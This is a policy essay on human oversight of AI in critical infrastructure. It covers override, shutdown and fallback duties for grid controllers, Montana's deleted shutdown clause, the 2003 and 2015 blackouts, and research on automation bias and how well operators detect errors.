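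Whether an action needs human approval can depend as much on its direction as on its speed. Closing a gas valve after an earthquake is usually the safe choice, so a rule could allow the valve to close automatically. The rule could still require approval to reopen it, since reopening can wait until a crew has checked for leaks. Such a rule doesn't work for the battery controller, because either charging or discharging can be the wrong action.

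People can still make many of the decisions about a fast system. Under the battery controller's policy, someone has to set the operating limits, confirm that a retrained model has passed its tests, and decide whether a withdrawn model may return to service. There might be three such decisions a month, and an engineer could spend a day on each. SB 833 came close to this arrangement but left out the limits. It allowed an agency that found approval too disruptive to review the system's actions only from time to time. This exception would have been much safer if it had also required the agency to set limits that the AI could not change, have a qualified person approve them, and let whoever was monitoring the system stop it.

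## Override, shutdown and running without the AI

A control room needs to be able to override an AI system, shut it down, and run the grid without it. Having one of these abilities does not guarantee the others. Public debate tends to treat stopping an AI as a single ability, often called a kill switch, but operators must still run the grid after they stop the system.

### Three separate abilities

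An override changes or cancels one output of the AI system. A shutdown ends the system's control of the facility entirely. A fallback is a manual or conventional method of running the facility without the AI.

When an operator overrides one of the battery controller's set points, the override lasts only four seconds, because the model then sends a new set point. To keep a battery at 20 MW for an hour, the operator also needs software that blocks the model's later orders to that battery. A shutdown blocks the model's orders to every battery, but it leaves 1,500 MW of equipment without instructions unless a backup program is ready to send them. The company might have a backup program but be unable to use it, for example if only the developer can withdraw the model's access to the batteries. The model and the backup program could then both send orders, repeatedly overriding each other.

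The switching assistant has the opposite problem. An operator can override it by rejecting a draft and shut it down by closing a window, but working without it depends on the operator's own ability to write a correct switching order, which the company cannot develop at short notice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires a way to stop a high-risk system safely, would do little to preserve that ability.

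The company also may not be able to choose when a shutdown happens. A supplier's servers can fail, or a contract can end. A government order could become another cause under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which two members of Congress proposed in July 2026. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI companies to shut down or slow models that the government considers too dangerous. If the switching assistant ran on one of those models, the grid company could lose it overnight because of an event in another industry.

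### Montana's deleted clause

Montana came close to requiring both a shutdown and a fallback. Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) in January 2025. Its fourth section would have required deployers of AI that controlled critical infrastructure, in whole or in part, to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". In a full shutdown, they would have had to consider, "as appropriate", any disruption to the infrastructure. They would also have had to implement, annually review and test a risk management policy that included a fallback for continuing operations and keeping control of the facility without the AI.

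A "reasonable" time is vague, but a fixed limit would have been worse because some systems need a replacement much sooner than others. The battery controller needs one within seconds, while a waterworks with several hours of treated water in its tanks could take much longer to replace a model that sets the chlorine dose.

"Human control" is harder to apply. Nobody can set a fleet of batteries by hand every four seconds, so the company could never have complied with a literal reading. The fallback clause supports a more practical reading, because it required only that the company keep control without "the artificial intelligence system". A conventional program supervised by an operator would have met that requirement, and a second AI system from another developer arguably would have too.

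The clause on disruption was weak because a company could comply by considering the disruption and still cause it. The clause also applied "when enacting a full shutdown", which is too late to start thinking about a system that can upset the grid in two seconds. A smaller flaw was that "annually" stood next to "review" in the testing duty, so a company could have argued that it had to reread the policy every year but test the fallback only once. Like the enacted law, the bill set no penalty and named no authority to check compliance.

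Even so, the original section would have required a company to find out whether its power station could run without the AI. The Senate's energy and technology committee heard the bill on 30 January and passed an amended version without that duty, 13–0, on 25 February (LegiScan, *MT SB212*, 2025). Zolnikov had requested the amendment himself. The Montana Legislature's marked-up text shows that it replaced all three parts of the section with the present duty to develop a policy after deployment. It also limited the section to "critical" AI and added the long list of exclusions.

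The reasons for deleting the clause are unclear, because the amendment has no statement of purpose and press coverage did not supply one. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) describes the change as a softening of the rules but does not explain who wanted it. Three days after the committee vote, Zolnikov described a general approach to AI in an interview for the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*: "Let’s open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". That approach supports keeping the clause as much as deleting it, since a shutdown duty for power stations and dams is already a narrow restriction.

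Somebody presumably objected to the shutdown and fallback requirements themselves, perhaps because of their cost or the risk of a forced shutdown. If the only worry had been that the duty covered too many minor systems, adding the word "critical" would have been enough, and the committee could have left the requirements in place. General hostility to regulation doesn't fully explain the objection, because the shutdown clause first appeared in a bill from people who wanted fewer rules for computing. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill came out of the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank on whose board Zolnikov sits.

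Neither chamber held a floor vote on the clause. The Senate passed the amended bill 50–0 on 1 March, and the House passed it 61–38 on 28 March. Only three House Democrats supported it, according to *Senate Bill 212*, a vote tracker for Montana Free Press (Olness and Dietrich, 2025). The missing shutdown duty alone probably does not explain the low support among House Democrats, because all 18 Senate Democrats had voted for the same text.

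The amendment also affected what Montana can require later. The act allows the state to restrict lawful computing only for a compelling government interest, and it lists some examples. One example in the original bill was ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure "can be shut down" and returned to human control. The enacted version replaced this with ensuring that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a state agency could still defend a shutdown rule as protection of the public. But a company challenging the rule could point out that the legislature removed the shutdown language from the bill.

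### Reports of a duty that does not exist

Many descriptions of Montana's law still include the deleted clause. western​mt.news' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* listed "a shutdown mechanism" and compulsory annual reviews among the signed law's safeguards. Recording Law's *Montana AI Laws and Regulation (2026)*, a legal reference page, tells companies to review their policies every year and maintain fallback mechanisms "for restoring human oversight". Captain Compliance, which sells compliance software, wrote that the law requires a kill switch.

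Section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated requires only a reasonable risk management policy. It does not mention shutdown, fallback, annual review or human oversight. A careful company might include all of these in its policy, but the company decides whether to do so and which recognised framework to consider.

The error is easy to make because the bill's official short title never changed. LegiScan and the Montana Free Press tracker still list it as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". A company that believes the title will only take more precautions than the law requires. The mistake matters more for legislators in other states, who could cite Montana as proof that a shutdown duty works in practice even though no company has ever had to meet one there.

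### When switching off is dangerous

An operator might shut down the battery controller as a safety measure while the batteries are supplying 1,500 MW. If the batteries responded by dropping to zero, the effect on the example grid would be the same as the sudden loss of a large nuclear unit with that output. Frequency would start to fall at 0.225 Hz per second and, if nothing else responded, would drop by half a hertz in about 2.2 seconds.

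If operators shut down the model on an ordinary afternoon, the governors of the remaining power stations would stop the fall in frequency, and the company's emergency reserve would cover 1,500 MW, the worst single loss it plans for. Most customers would notice nothing. But operators are more likely to shut down the model when the grid is behaving strangely and they have begun to distrust what they see.

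For example, a 1,500 MW power station might have failed a minute earlier and the batteries gone to full output to replace it. An operator who sees every battery discharging at once might suspect the model and press the button. The other power stations would then have to make up for both losses, 3,000 MW in all, with a reserve meant for half of that. Low inertia would make frequency fall faster. On a windy night with few heavy rotors turning, the inertia constant might be 2 seconds instead of 4, and losing the batteries alone would then pull frequency down at 0.45 Hz per second.

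If the batteries were charging when the operator shut down the model, frequency would rise instead. That is usually easier to handle, since power stations can reduce output faster than they can increase it, but a large enough rise will cause some of them to disconnect to avoid damage.

A faulty model should still be taken out of control, but the law should require a safe way to stop the system, and engineers have to design that stop as carefully as they design the controller.

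### Safer ways to stop

A fail-safe design puts equipment into a known safe state when something fails. On a train, for example, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a broken hose stops the train. A battery fleet has no such state. Zero output is safe for the batteries, but for a grid that depends on them, it is like losing a large power station.

One alternative is to hold the last set point. Each battery keeps doing what it was doing when the commands stopped, which avoids a sudden change in power on the grid and gives the operators a little time to decide what to do. If the batteries hold 3,000 megawatt-hours and are discharging at 1,500 MW, they will be empty in two hours, all at about the same time. Holding also keeps the model's last command in effect, and that command may be the mistake that made the operator shut the model down.

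Another option is to ramp the batteries down. If they go from 1,500 MW to zero over ten minutes, the grid loses 150 MW a minute, a rate other power stations can follow. If those stations lag a full minute behind, the shortfall at any moment is about 150 MW, and with the same ideal governor response as in the earlier examples, frequency would settle only about 0.01 Hz low. The ramp uses 125 megawatt-hours, so it works only if the batteries have that much left. It also adds no supply, so at the evening peak the company would still end up 1,500 MW short, though it would have had ten minutes to start other plants or choose which customers to disconnect.

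The third option, and usually the best, is to hand over to a simple conventional controller. The worked policy for the battery controller does this with the company's old control program. The old program has to run all the time, without sending its orders to the batteries, so that it is ready to take over when the model stops. It should also start from the batteries' actual output and then move towards its own target, which control engineers call bumpless transfer. In the worked policy, the model can never be more than 450 MW away from the old program, so three rounds of 150 MW are enough to close the gap.

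| What the batteries do | Effect in the first seconds | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Drop to zero | Up to 1,500 MW lost at once | Dangerous when the grid is already in trouble |
| Hold the last set point | None | Keeps a wrong order in force; batteries run empty or full |
| Ramp down over ten minutes | Very small | The supply still disappears |
| Follow the old program | Small, if the transfer is bumpless | The old program may share the fault |

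The weakness in the last row is serious. If a broken frequency meter gave the model false readings, and the old program reads the same meter, the handover achieves nothing. It also achieves nothing if both programs send their orders through one network and that network has failed. Each battery therefore needs an instruction stored in its own electronics for when it receives no orders from either program. The battery might hold its output for five minutes and then ramp down, while its built-in response to frequency keeps working.

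Together, these designs provide the graceful degradation that Sheh and Stanley list among the needs of critical infrastructure. The company first loses the model's fine control, then all central control, and only at the end, slowly, the power itself. An operator who has reason to suspect the model but no proof can also take an intermediate step, such as narrowing the band in which the model may act from 450 MW to 100 MW. Operators may be more willing to act early if they have options between full trust and full shutdown.

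### Ukraine in December 2015

The best-known case of a return to manual operation, which did not involve AI, followed a cyberattack on three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies. On 23 December 2015, attackers who had spent months inside the companies' computer networks took over operators' workstations and began opening circuit breakers at dozens of substations. The US Department of Homeland Security reported in an alert two months later that about 225,000 customers had lost power.

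The operators lost the ability to override almost at once. At one company, an operator watched the cursor move by itself as the attackers opened breakers, could not regain control of the mouse, and then found that the attackers had changed the password. The attackers also damaged the devices that carried commands to the substations, erased workstations and flooded a call centre with calls. Even after the companies had removed the attackers from their systems, staff could not simply close the breakers again from the control room.

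The fallback worked, however. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, and power returned within one to six hours, depending on the area. The companies had staff who knew the network, vehicles, and switchgear that a person could operate on site. But more than two months later the control centres were still not fully working, and workers had to operate some breakers by hand.

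The case supports putting a fallback duty in AI law more than it supports a shutdown duty. Stopping the compromised system was necessary, but power came back because staff could work without it. The case also suggests that a fallback may have to last for months. A company that could spare ten people to stand in substations for one night might not be able to spare them for that long, and a drill of an hour or two would not reveal the problem.

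The comparison would be a reasonable model for losing the switching assistant, because a breaker stays closed once somebody has closed it, so a few crews can restore a town one substation at a time. It doesn't extend to the battery controller. Keeping frequency steady requires new decisions every few seconds, which no number of crews could make by hand, so the controller's fallback has to be automatic.

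### What a fallback costs

Some of the cost comes from keeping the old control program licensed, secured and up to date, although nobody uses it on most days. The company could easily neglect it without noticing. For example, if the company bought another 200 MW of batteries and connected them only to the model, the old program could control only part of the fleet, and the operators would discover this during an emergency. They would find the problem sooner if they regularly handed control to the old program. Doing this for an hour a month would do little more than slightly worsen frequency control during that hour, and a cautious company could begin with a tenth of the batteries.

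People are usually more expensive. Staffing one additional post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, or about five employees at 1,800 hours each. If each employee costs $150,000 a year with benefits, the post costs $750,000. That is less than eight cents a year per person for a grid that serves ten million people, but $37.50 per customer for a waterworks with 20,000 customers, and the extra operator might never have to intervene. It would make more sense for a small utility to train its existing staff and keep one of them on call, or to share a trained crew with its neighbours.

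Savings from AI often come out of the budget for the staff who would do the work if it failed. Checking 40 of the switching assistant's drafts takes operators 6 hours 40 minutes a day. If an operator needs 30 minutes to write an order by hand, writing all 40 would take 20 hours. A company that cuts its staff to match the lower figure loses most of its fallback. If its operators can find 8 hours a day for switching when the assistant fails, they can write 16 orders, and 24 repairs have to wait.

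That may be acceptable for a week. Many repairs can wait, and a fallback does not have to match the AI on an ordinary day. But a legislature should specify the level of service it wants. The original Montana bill required a company to "continue operations" without the AI, which could mean normal service, reduced service or only the most basic service. A better duty would require the company to state in its policy how much of its normal work the fallback can do and for how long, and then to confirm those figures in a drill.

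Money cannot quickly replace operators' skill. An operator who has spent three years only accepting or rejecting the assistant's drafts may still recognise a correct switching order but be unable to write one under pressure. New operators may never have learned to write one. If the control room worked without the assistant for one day a month to give operators practice, it would lose about 3 percent of the time the assistant saves, or some 160 hours a year. Six operators sharing the desk in twelve-hour shifts would each get four practice shifts a year. The first few drills should probably be on quiet Sundays, but the company should not hold all of them then.

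Grid companies already accept this kind of expense when they rehearse the move to a backup control centre, and few people call the centre a waste even though it usually stands empty. The objection has more force where no conventional method can do the AI's job. A future grid might have so many small batteries, cars and heat pumps that only a learned model could coordinate them, and a duty to be able to run without AI would then forbid that arrangement. A legislature could allow for this by accepting a second, independently built model, or a plan to run the grid at lower output until the first model is repaired. It would be wise to ask the company for evidence that nothing else works before it dismantles the old system, because removing that system would itself make the claim true.

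## How well people catch the errors of automated systems

Every oversight duty assumes that a competent person will notice a problem in time to override the model or shut it down. Psychologists began testing that assumption decades before anyone proposed AI for control rooms. Their experiments suggest that people are poor at monitoring a machine that is nearly always right. It is less certain that professionals are as poor at this when doing their own jobs.

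Automation bias is the tendency to rely too readily on an automated system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that it has led people in aviation and monitoring work to overlook problems that a system failed to flag and to act on a system's bad advice. A control room operator might miss an overloaded line because no alarm sounded, or accept a switching order from the system that names the wrong line.

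An operator who loses situational awareness no longer has an accurate picture of what the grid is doing and where it is heading. Skill decay is the gradual loss of abilities that the operator no longer practises. These problems can occur separately. For example, an operator who distrusts the battery controller may still not know what to do after switching it off.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Bainbridge (1983) observed that engineers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's remaining tasks are usually to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at both.

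Operators find it hard to monitor an automated system because so little happens. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot pay effective attention to a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. The operators in the earlier examples work twelve-hour shifts. Making them write down readings does not solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a 2026 review, lists several ways that air traffic controllers' attention fails, including slower responses when automation handles routine tasks. Operators therefore have to rely mostly on alarms to detect problems, and Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm stopped working.

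Taking over is difficult because skills fade. An experienced operator moves a process smoothly to a new level, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct. After a few years of only monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, whereas the battery controller sends 225 rounds of orders in 15 minutes.

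Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions. If a company uses a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, nobody can confirm in real time that it is deciding correctly. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task", Bainbridge wrote. This describes the battery controller well but the switching assistant less well, because a trained operator knows the rules for a switching order and can check the draft against them.

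Automatic control can even hide a failure by compensating for it. If a power station slowly lost output and the battery controller made up the difference, the grid's frequency would look normal until the batteries ran out. Bainbridge concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully as people do. A company can follow this advice and still have the graceful degradation that Sheh and Stanley want for critical infrastructure if the equipment reduces its output gradually while a loud alarm alerts the operator to the cause.

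Much of this was reasoning from a handful of older studies, and later researchers tested parts of it directly.

### When the system is usually right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported an early test in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. For some participants, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. People noticed far fewer of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant. In a second experiment, where monitoring was the only task, people were good at noticing failures whatever the system's reliability. People seem to stop checking a predictable system when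 they have other work to do, as most control room operators do.

Bad advice can also change an expert's mind. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better but still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent. No grid company would knowingly use an assistant that was wrong 30 percent of the time, but such frequent errors should, if anything, have made the radiologists more suspicious.

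Other studies of medical experts report much smaller effects. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), experts judged whether more than 25 percent of the cells in a tissue sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI estimate. They changed their answer after seeing it in 67 of 560 assessments, 29 times from wrong to right and 38 times from right to wrong. The researchers put automation bias at about 7 percent, or 38 out of 560. That figure understates how often wrong advice misled the experts, because the 560 assessments include every case in which the AI was right. A fairer measure would count only assessments in which the expert began with the right answer and then received wrong advice.

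Motivation may explain some of the variation. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine tested paid online workers on tasks they knew little about, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker when experts did tasks from their own jobs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found people from the US Military Academy less prone to automation bias than the general public. The researchers suggest that training in decision-making helps, but comparing the two groups cannot show whether the difference comes from training or from who chooses a military career.

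The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort. The company builds this effect into its interface if the switching assistant's operator can accept a draft with one click but must write a paragraph to reject it.

### When the system takes over more of the decision

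Researchers use the term "degree of automation" for how much of a task a system takes over. A program with a low degree of automation might highlight an overloaded line. One with a higher degree would recommend a response, and one with a still higher degree would carry out the response itself.

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, report that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but people were less aware of the situation and performed worse after the system failed. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average rank correlation between the degree of automation and performance was 0.51 in normal operation and −0.34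 after a failure. The experiments differed a good deal, and few of them tested professionals in realistic settings.

The harm seemed most likely when automation moved from analysing information to choosing an action. This matters for laws that exempt advisory tools. A load forecaster only analyses information, but the wildfire shut-off model and the switching assistant propose actions for a person to decide on. Ohio's bill treats all three much the same. If the meta-analysis is right, the wildfire model and the switching assistant need closer oversight than the forecaster.

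*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the trade-off on crews of licensed nuclear operators, who carried out realistic procedures in a full-scale plant simulator with varying degrees of automation. The crews' situational awareness improved as automation increased, although it was predicted to decline. The expected changes in workload and in performance after failures did not appear.

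Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment was not a proper test. In the simulator, a valve in the plant failed, while the software that helped the crews with their procedures kept working. The awareness test measured whether crews knew which readings were important, not whether they knew the current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might also have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings did show signs of the predicted trade-off. The objection about the valve is the most serious, because a crew that handles a stuck valve well with working software might still fail to notice faulty software. But the reply does not show that the lumberjack effect occurs in nuclear control rooms either, and Wickens and colleagues accept that the question is open.

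*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer experiment in which 204 undergraduates controlled simulated air traffic through three half-hour scenarios. For half of the students, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude and left them to decide whether to act. For the other half, it moved the aircraft apart by itself. In both groups, it handled 24 conflicts correctly and missed six. Students with the highlighting tool responded faster to the missed conflicts, as the lumberjack effect predicts. However, an 80 percent success rate is far below what control room operators would accept, and the students had only a few hours' practice, far less than professional air traffic controllers.

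### What recent studies of control rooms can show

Much recent research on AI in grids, railways and process plants has not measured how often working professionals catch bad advice. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) tested four groups of 23 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. Each group had a different combination of alarms, on-screen procedures and AI support. In the third experiment of *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), 33 people from a university's volunteer pool judged how well an AI spotted people. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), people assess the AI, but nobody assesses how well they supervise it.

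At least one tool is in real use on power grids. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025) describes GridOptions, which offers operators at a transmission company several plans for relieving overloaded lines. The operators keep full control over what is carried out. Offering several plans may encourage them to compare options rather than simply accept a single recommendation. This is plausible, but it needs to be tested with a set of plans that are all bad.

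AI4REALNET, a European research project on electricity, railways and air traffic control, may eventually provide better evidence. Its researchers are building AI assistants for three arrangements: full human control, joint learning by people and AI, and full control by AI. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to September 2025, sets out 62 measures and 12 test scenarios, some with simulated cyberattacks and equipment failures. The researchers had written protocols for measuring operators' workload and trust, but the report contains no results from operators. A February presentation (AI4REALNET, 2026) showed the AI agents connected to a simulated power grid and an operator's screen with an alarm function. Lawmakers lack a figure for how often professional operators reject wrong advice, and a team with that equipment could measure it by deliberately giving operators such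 advice.

### The silent alarm of August 2003

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 shows how control room operators can miss a software failure. At about 14:14, the alarm program at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped working without any warning. The program was conventional software, and operators relied on it to tell them when something changed. A screen with no new alarms looks the same whether the grid is healthy or the program has failed.

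For most of the next hour this did no harm. btw.media, drawing on the official investigation, reports that the grid was within its operating limits until shortly before 15:05. Then a 345-kilovolt line touched a tree and disconnected. Two more high-voltage lines failed in the same way, and the operators knew about none of these failures, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Neighbouring companies phoned to report signs of trouble, but the screens at FirstEnergy still looked normal. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), the operators did not begin to suspect the alarm program for more than 90 minutes. Soon afterwards the failures spread too fast for anyone to stop them, and about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario lost power.

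The alarm was only partly to blame. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout* lists two other failings at FirstEnergy. The company did not routinely use an effective contingency analysis, which might have revealed the danger without any alarm, and it had no procedures to keep operators aware of whether their monitoring tools were working. Trees were also too close to the lines.

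During the blackout, nobody noticed that the alarm had stopped, a problem Bainbridge had raised twenty years earlier. In its final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force (2004) called above all for mandatory reliability rules with substantial penalties. Standard TOP-010 now requires a separate automated check that warns when the alarm program has stopped working. An AI system that groups alarms or names their cause needs the same kind of check, but it can also fail in a way that a simple check would miss, by continuing to run while leaving out an important alarm.

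### How many errors would get through

The operator of the switching assistant has to decide on every draft, rather than monitor a silent screen. The danger, which NERC's 2024 white paper described, is that approval can become habitual button-pressing. A manager who read only the log would still see 40 approvals a day and could not tell whether the operator had read the drafts carefully or approved them out of habit.

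A simple formula shows what this could cost:

missed errors = number of drafts × share that are wrong × (1 − share of wrong drafts caught)

At 40 drafts a day, the assistant writes 14,600 a year. If 1 percent are wrong, operators who catch 90 percent of the 146 errors miss about 15, and operators who catch half miss 73. The error and catch rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured them for such an assistant.

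| Share of drafts that are wrong | Wrong drafts a year | Missed at 90% detection | Missed at 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 730 | 73 | 365 |
| 1% | 146 | 15 | 73 |
| 0.1% | 15 | 1 or 2 | 7 |

Most of these errors would not hurt anyone. Some would only waste a crew's morning, and the worker in the field would catch others when repeating each order back and testing the line before touching it. But 73 errors a year is more than one a week, and the crew would rely on that last check far more often than its designers intended.

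Operators can miss more errors after a model improves if they check its output less carefully. If the developer halves the error rate to 0.5 percent but the operators catch only half of the errors instead of 90 percent, the number that get through rises from 15 a year to about 37. If the developer instead cuts the error rate tenfold, to 0.1 percent, only about 15 errors a year would get through even if the operators approved everything without reading it. The research on complacency is therefore a weak argument against using a very reliable assistant, though a much stronger one against using an assistant that is merely good.

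The company should also compare the assistant with its operators' past record of writing orders by hand. If 0.5 percent of those orders were wrong, operators would have made 73 errors a year before anyone checked them. An assistant that got 1 percent of orders wrong would leave the same number of errors if operators caught half of its mistakes.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, drew a harsher conclusion from this kind of research in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green surveyed 41 policies and argued that people mostly cannot provide the oversight that the policies require. Such policies can then do harm by making a flawed system look acceptable, because a person is officially in charge of it, and by shifting blame for its errors from the people who built or bought it to the person who was supposed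 to catch them.

A utility could defend an AI assistant whose drafts are wrong 1 percent of the time by pointing out that an operator approves every one. If a bad draft then killed a lineworker, investigators would find the operator's approval in the log but no record that the operator had 60 other drafts to check that day. Something similar happened on a small scale in the investigation of the 2003 blackout, when NERC called FirstEnergy's operators "complicit" for not recognising that the alarm program had failed, although their employer had given them no procedure for finding out.

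Green was writing about government algorithms, which often make predictions about people, and some of the argument applies poorly to grid operators. An operator can check a switching order against the network diagram, whereas an official reviewing a prediction that a defendant will reoffend has no right answer to check it against. Green's argument also doesn't justify removing the operator, since catching half of the wrong orders is much better than catching none. It does show that a company shouldn't use the operator's presence as evidence that the assistant is safe.

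Green proposes instead to reverse the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. A grid company could meet this standard by testing its operators on wrong drafts in a simulator before relying on their approval. The EU AI Act requires oversight to be effective but does not set a detection rate that a company must demonstrate.

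### What might improve detection

Companies could respond to Green by improving oversight, but that can go wrong too. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) applies Bainbridge's idea of irony, in which a solution can enlarge the problem, to the usual remedies of training, procedures, design and further automation. For example, if a company requires the operator to tick a box beside every step of a switching order, the operator may tick the boxes without checking the steps.

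Training with seeded errors is probably the most promising remedy. The company mixes deliberately wrong drafts in with the real ones, and software stops any that the operator accepts from reaching a crew. Airports similarly project images of weapons onto X-rays of harmless bags. The 1993 flight simulation indirectly supports this approach, since people noticed more failures when the system's reliability varied.

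Merely telling people that an AI makes mistakes seems to achieve less. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants classified images by their proportions of dark and light cells, and a simulated AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. People who had been warned misclassified 32 percent of those images, compared with 35 percent for people who had not been warned and 4 percent for people who worked without the AI. The warning helped more in a later phase that tested whether people had absorbed the AI's mistakes, with error rates of 15 percent for people who had been warned and 24 percent for those who had not.

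Bainbridge thought it was a mistake to make a computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because the operators would stop trusting it. A company could reduce this risk by telling the operator immediately after each draft with a planted error that it was a test, or by keeping such tests in a simulator. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes a simulator test that put clinicians in a realistic ward to see whether they would reject unsafe AI recommendations or ask a senior colleague for help.

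Seeded errors help measure how many errors operators catch, even if they teach operators little. If operators catch 90 of 100 seeded errors, their true detection rate is probably between 83 and 95 percent, so they would probably miss between 7 and 25 of the year's 146 real errors. This estimate assumes the seeded errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, which the company would have to check against errors it discovers later.

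Independent checks have a sound engineering basis. A conventional program could test whether each switching order connects the line to earth, and contingency analysis could test whether the grid would stay secure with the line out. If the program caught 80 percent of the wrong drafts, about 29 a year would reach the operators. Operators who caught only half of those would let 15 through, the same number as operators who caught 90 percent without the program. But operators with the program would see wrong drafts even more rarely and might read less carefully as a result. A second human reader adds less protection than it seems if each reader relies on the other. The 2003 investigation supports routine contingency analysis, but it did not measure how well such checks catch an AI's errors.

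A display that shows the AI's uncertainty could direct the operator's attention to the drafts most likely to be wrong. Suppose the assistant marks 10 percent of its drafts as doubtful and these contain 80 percent of the errors. The operator would then have four drafts a day that needed special care, with an error rate of 8 percent. The other 36 would still contain about 29 errors a year, and the operator might skim them because they were unmarked. If the model were often confident and wrong, the display would be worse than having no display.

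Extra information about an AI's decision does not reliably protect people from its mistakes. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study of radiography, participants saw the AI's decision and a heatmap highlighting parts of the image. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). AI4REALNET's researchers are developing ways to estimate an AI's uncertainty but have not yet shown that such estimates help operators catch errors.

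Limits on workload have some experimental support. In the air traffic simulation, Griffiths and colleagues asked the students about their workload and fatigue every three minutes. When students reported a higher workload or more fatigue than usual for them, they went on to catch fewer of the conflicts the automation had missed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, experts under time pressure gave in to wrong advice no more often, but when they gave in, their estimates were further from the truth. Neither study tested whether limiting workload would improve error detection in a control room.

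Too little work can also be a problem, as Bainbridge's half-hour limit on attention implies. A rule that only capped the number of drafts per shift would protect the operator who has to check 100 of them, but not the night-shift operator who supervises the battery controller for twelve hours and never has to touch it. That operator might catch more errors if the company handed control to the old program for part of the shift, which would give the operator something to do besides watch.

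## The case for a narrow safeguard, premise by premise

Practice shifts, seeded errors and tested fallbacks cost money, and a law that required them would restrict how a company uses its own software. Supporters of a "right to compute" want governments to justify every such restriction under a very demanding legal test. They still accept a special duty for AI that controls critical infrastructure, and Montana has put both the test and the duty into law. Parts of their argument support stronger duties than Montana's.

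### The right to compute and its legal test

The idea of a right to compute grew partly out of cryptocurrency. In 2023 Senator Zolnikov, who later introduced Montana's Right to Compute Act, passed what MultiState describes as the country's first right-to-mine law. It protected Bitcoin miners, who run computers to earn the currency, from undue discrimination. The 2025 act protects almost every kind of computing, including hardware, software, sensors, networks and machine learning.

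The central section, codified as the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), lets government restrict private ownership or lawful use of computing only where the restriction is "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest". MultiState identifies this as strict scrutiny, the hardest test American courts apply to a law. Courts generally reserve it for fundamental rights such as free speech. The government must prove that its purpose is of the highest importance, that it needs the restriction to achieve that purpose, and that the restriction goes little further than the purpose requires.

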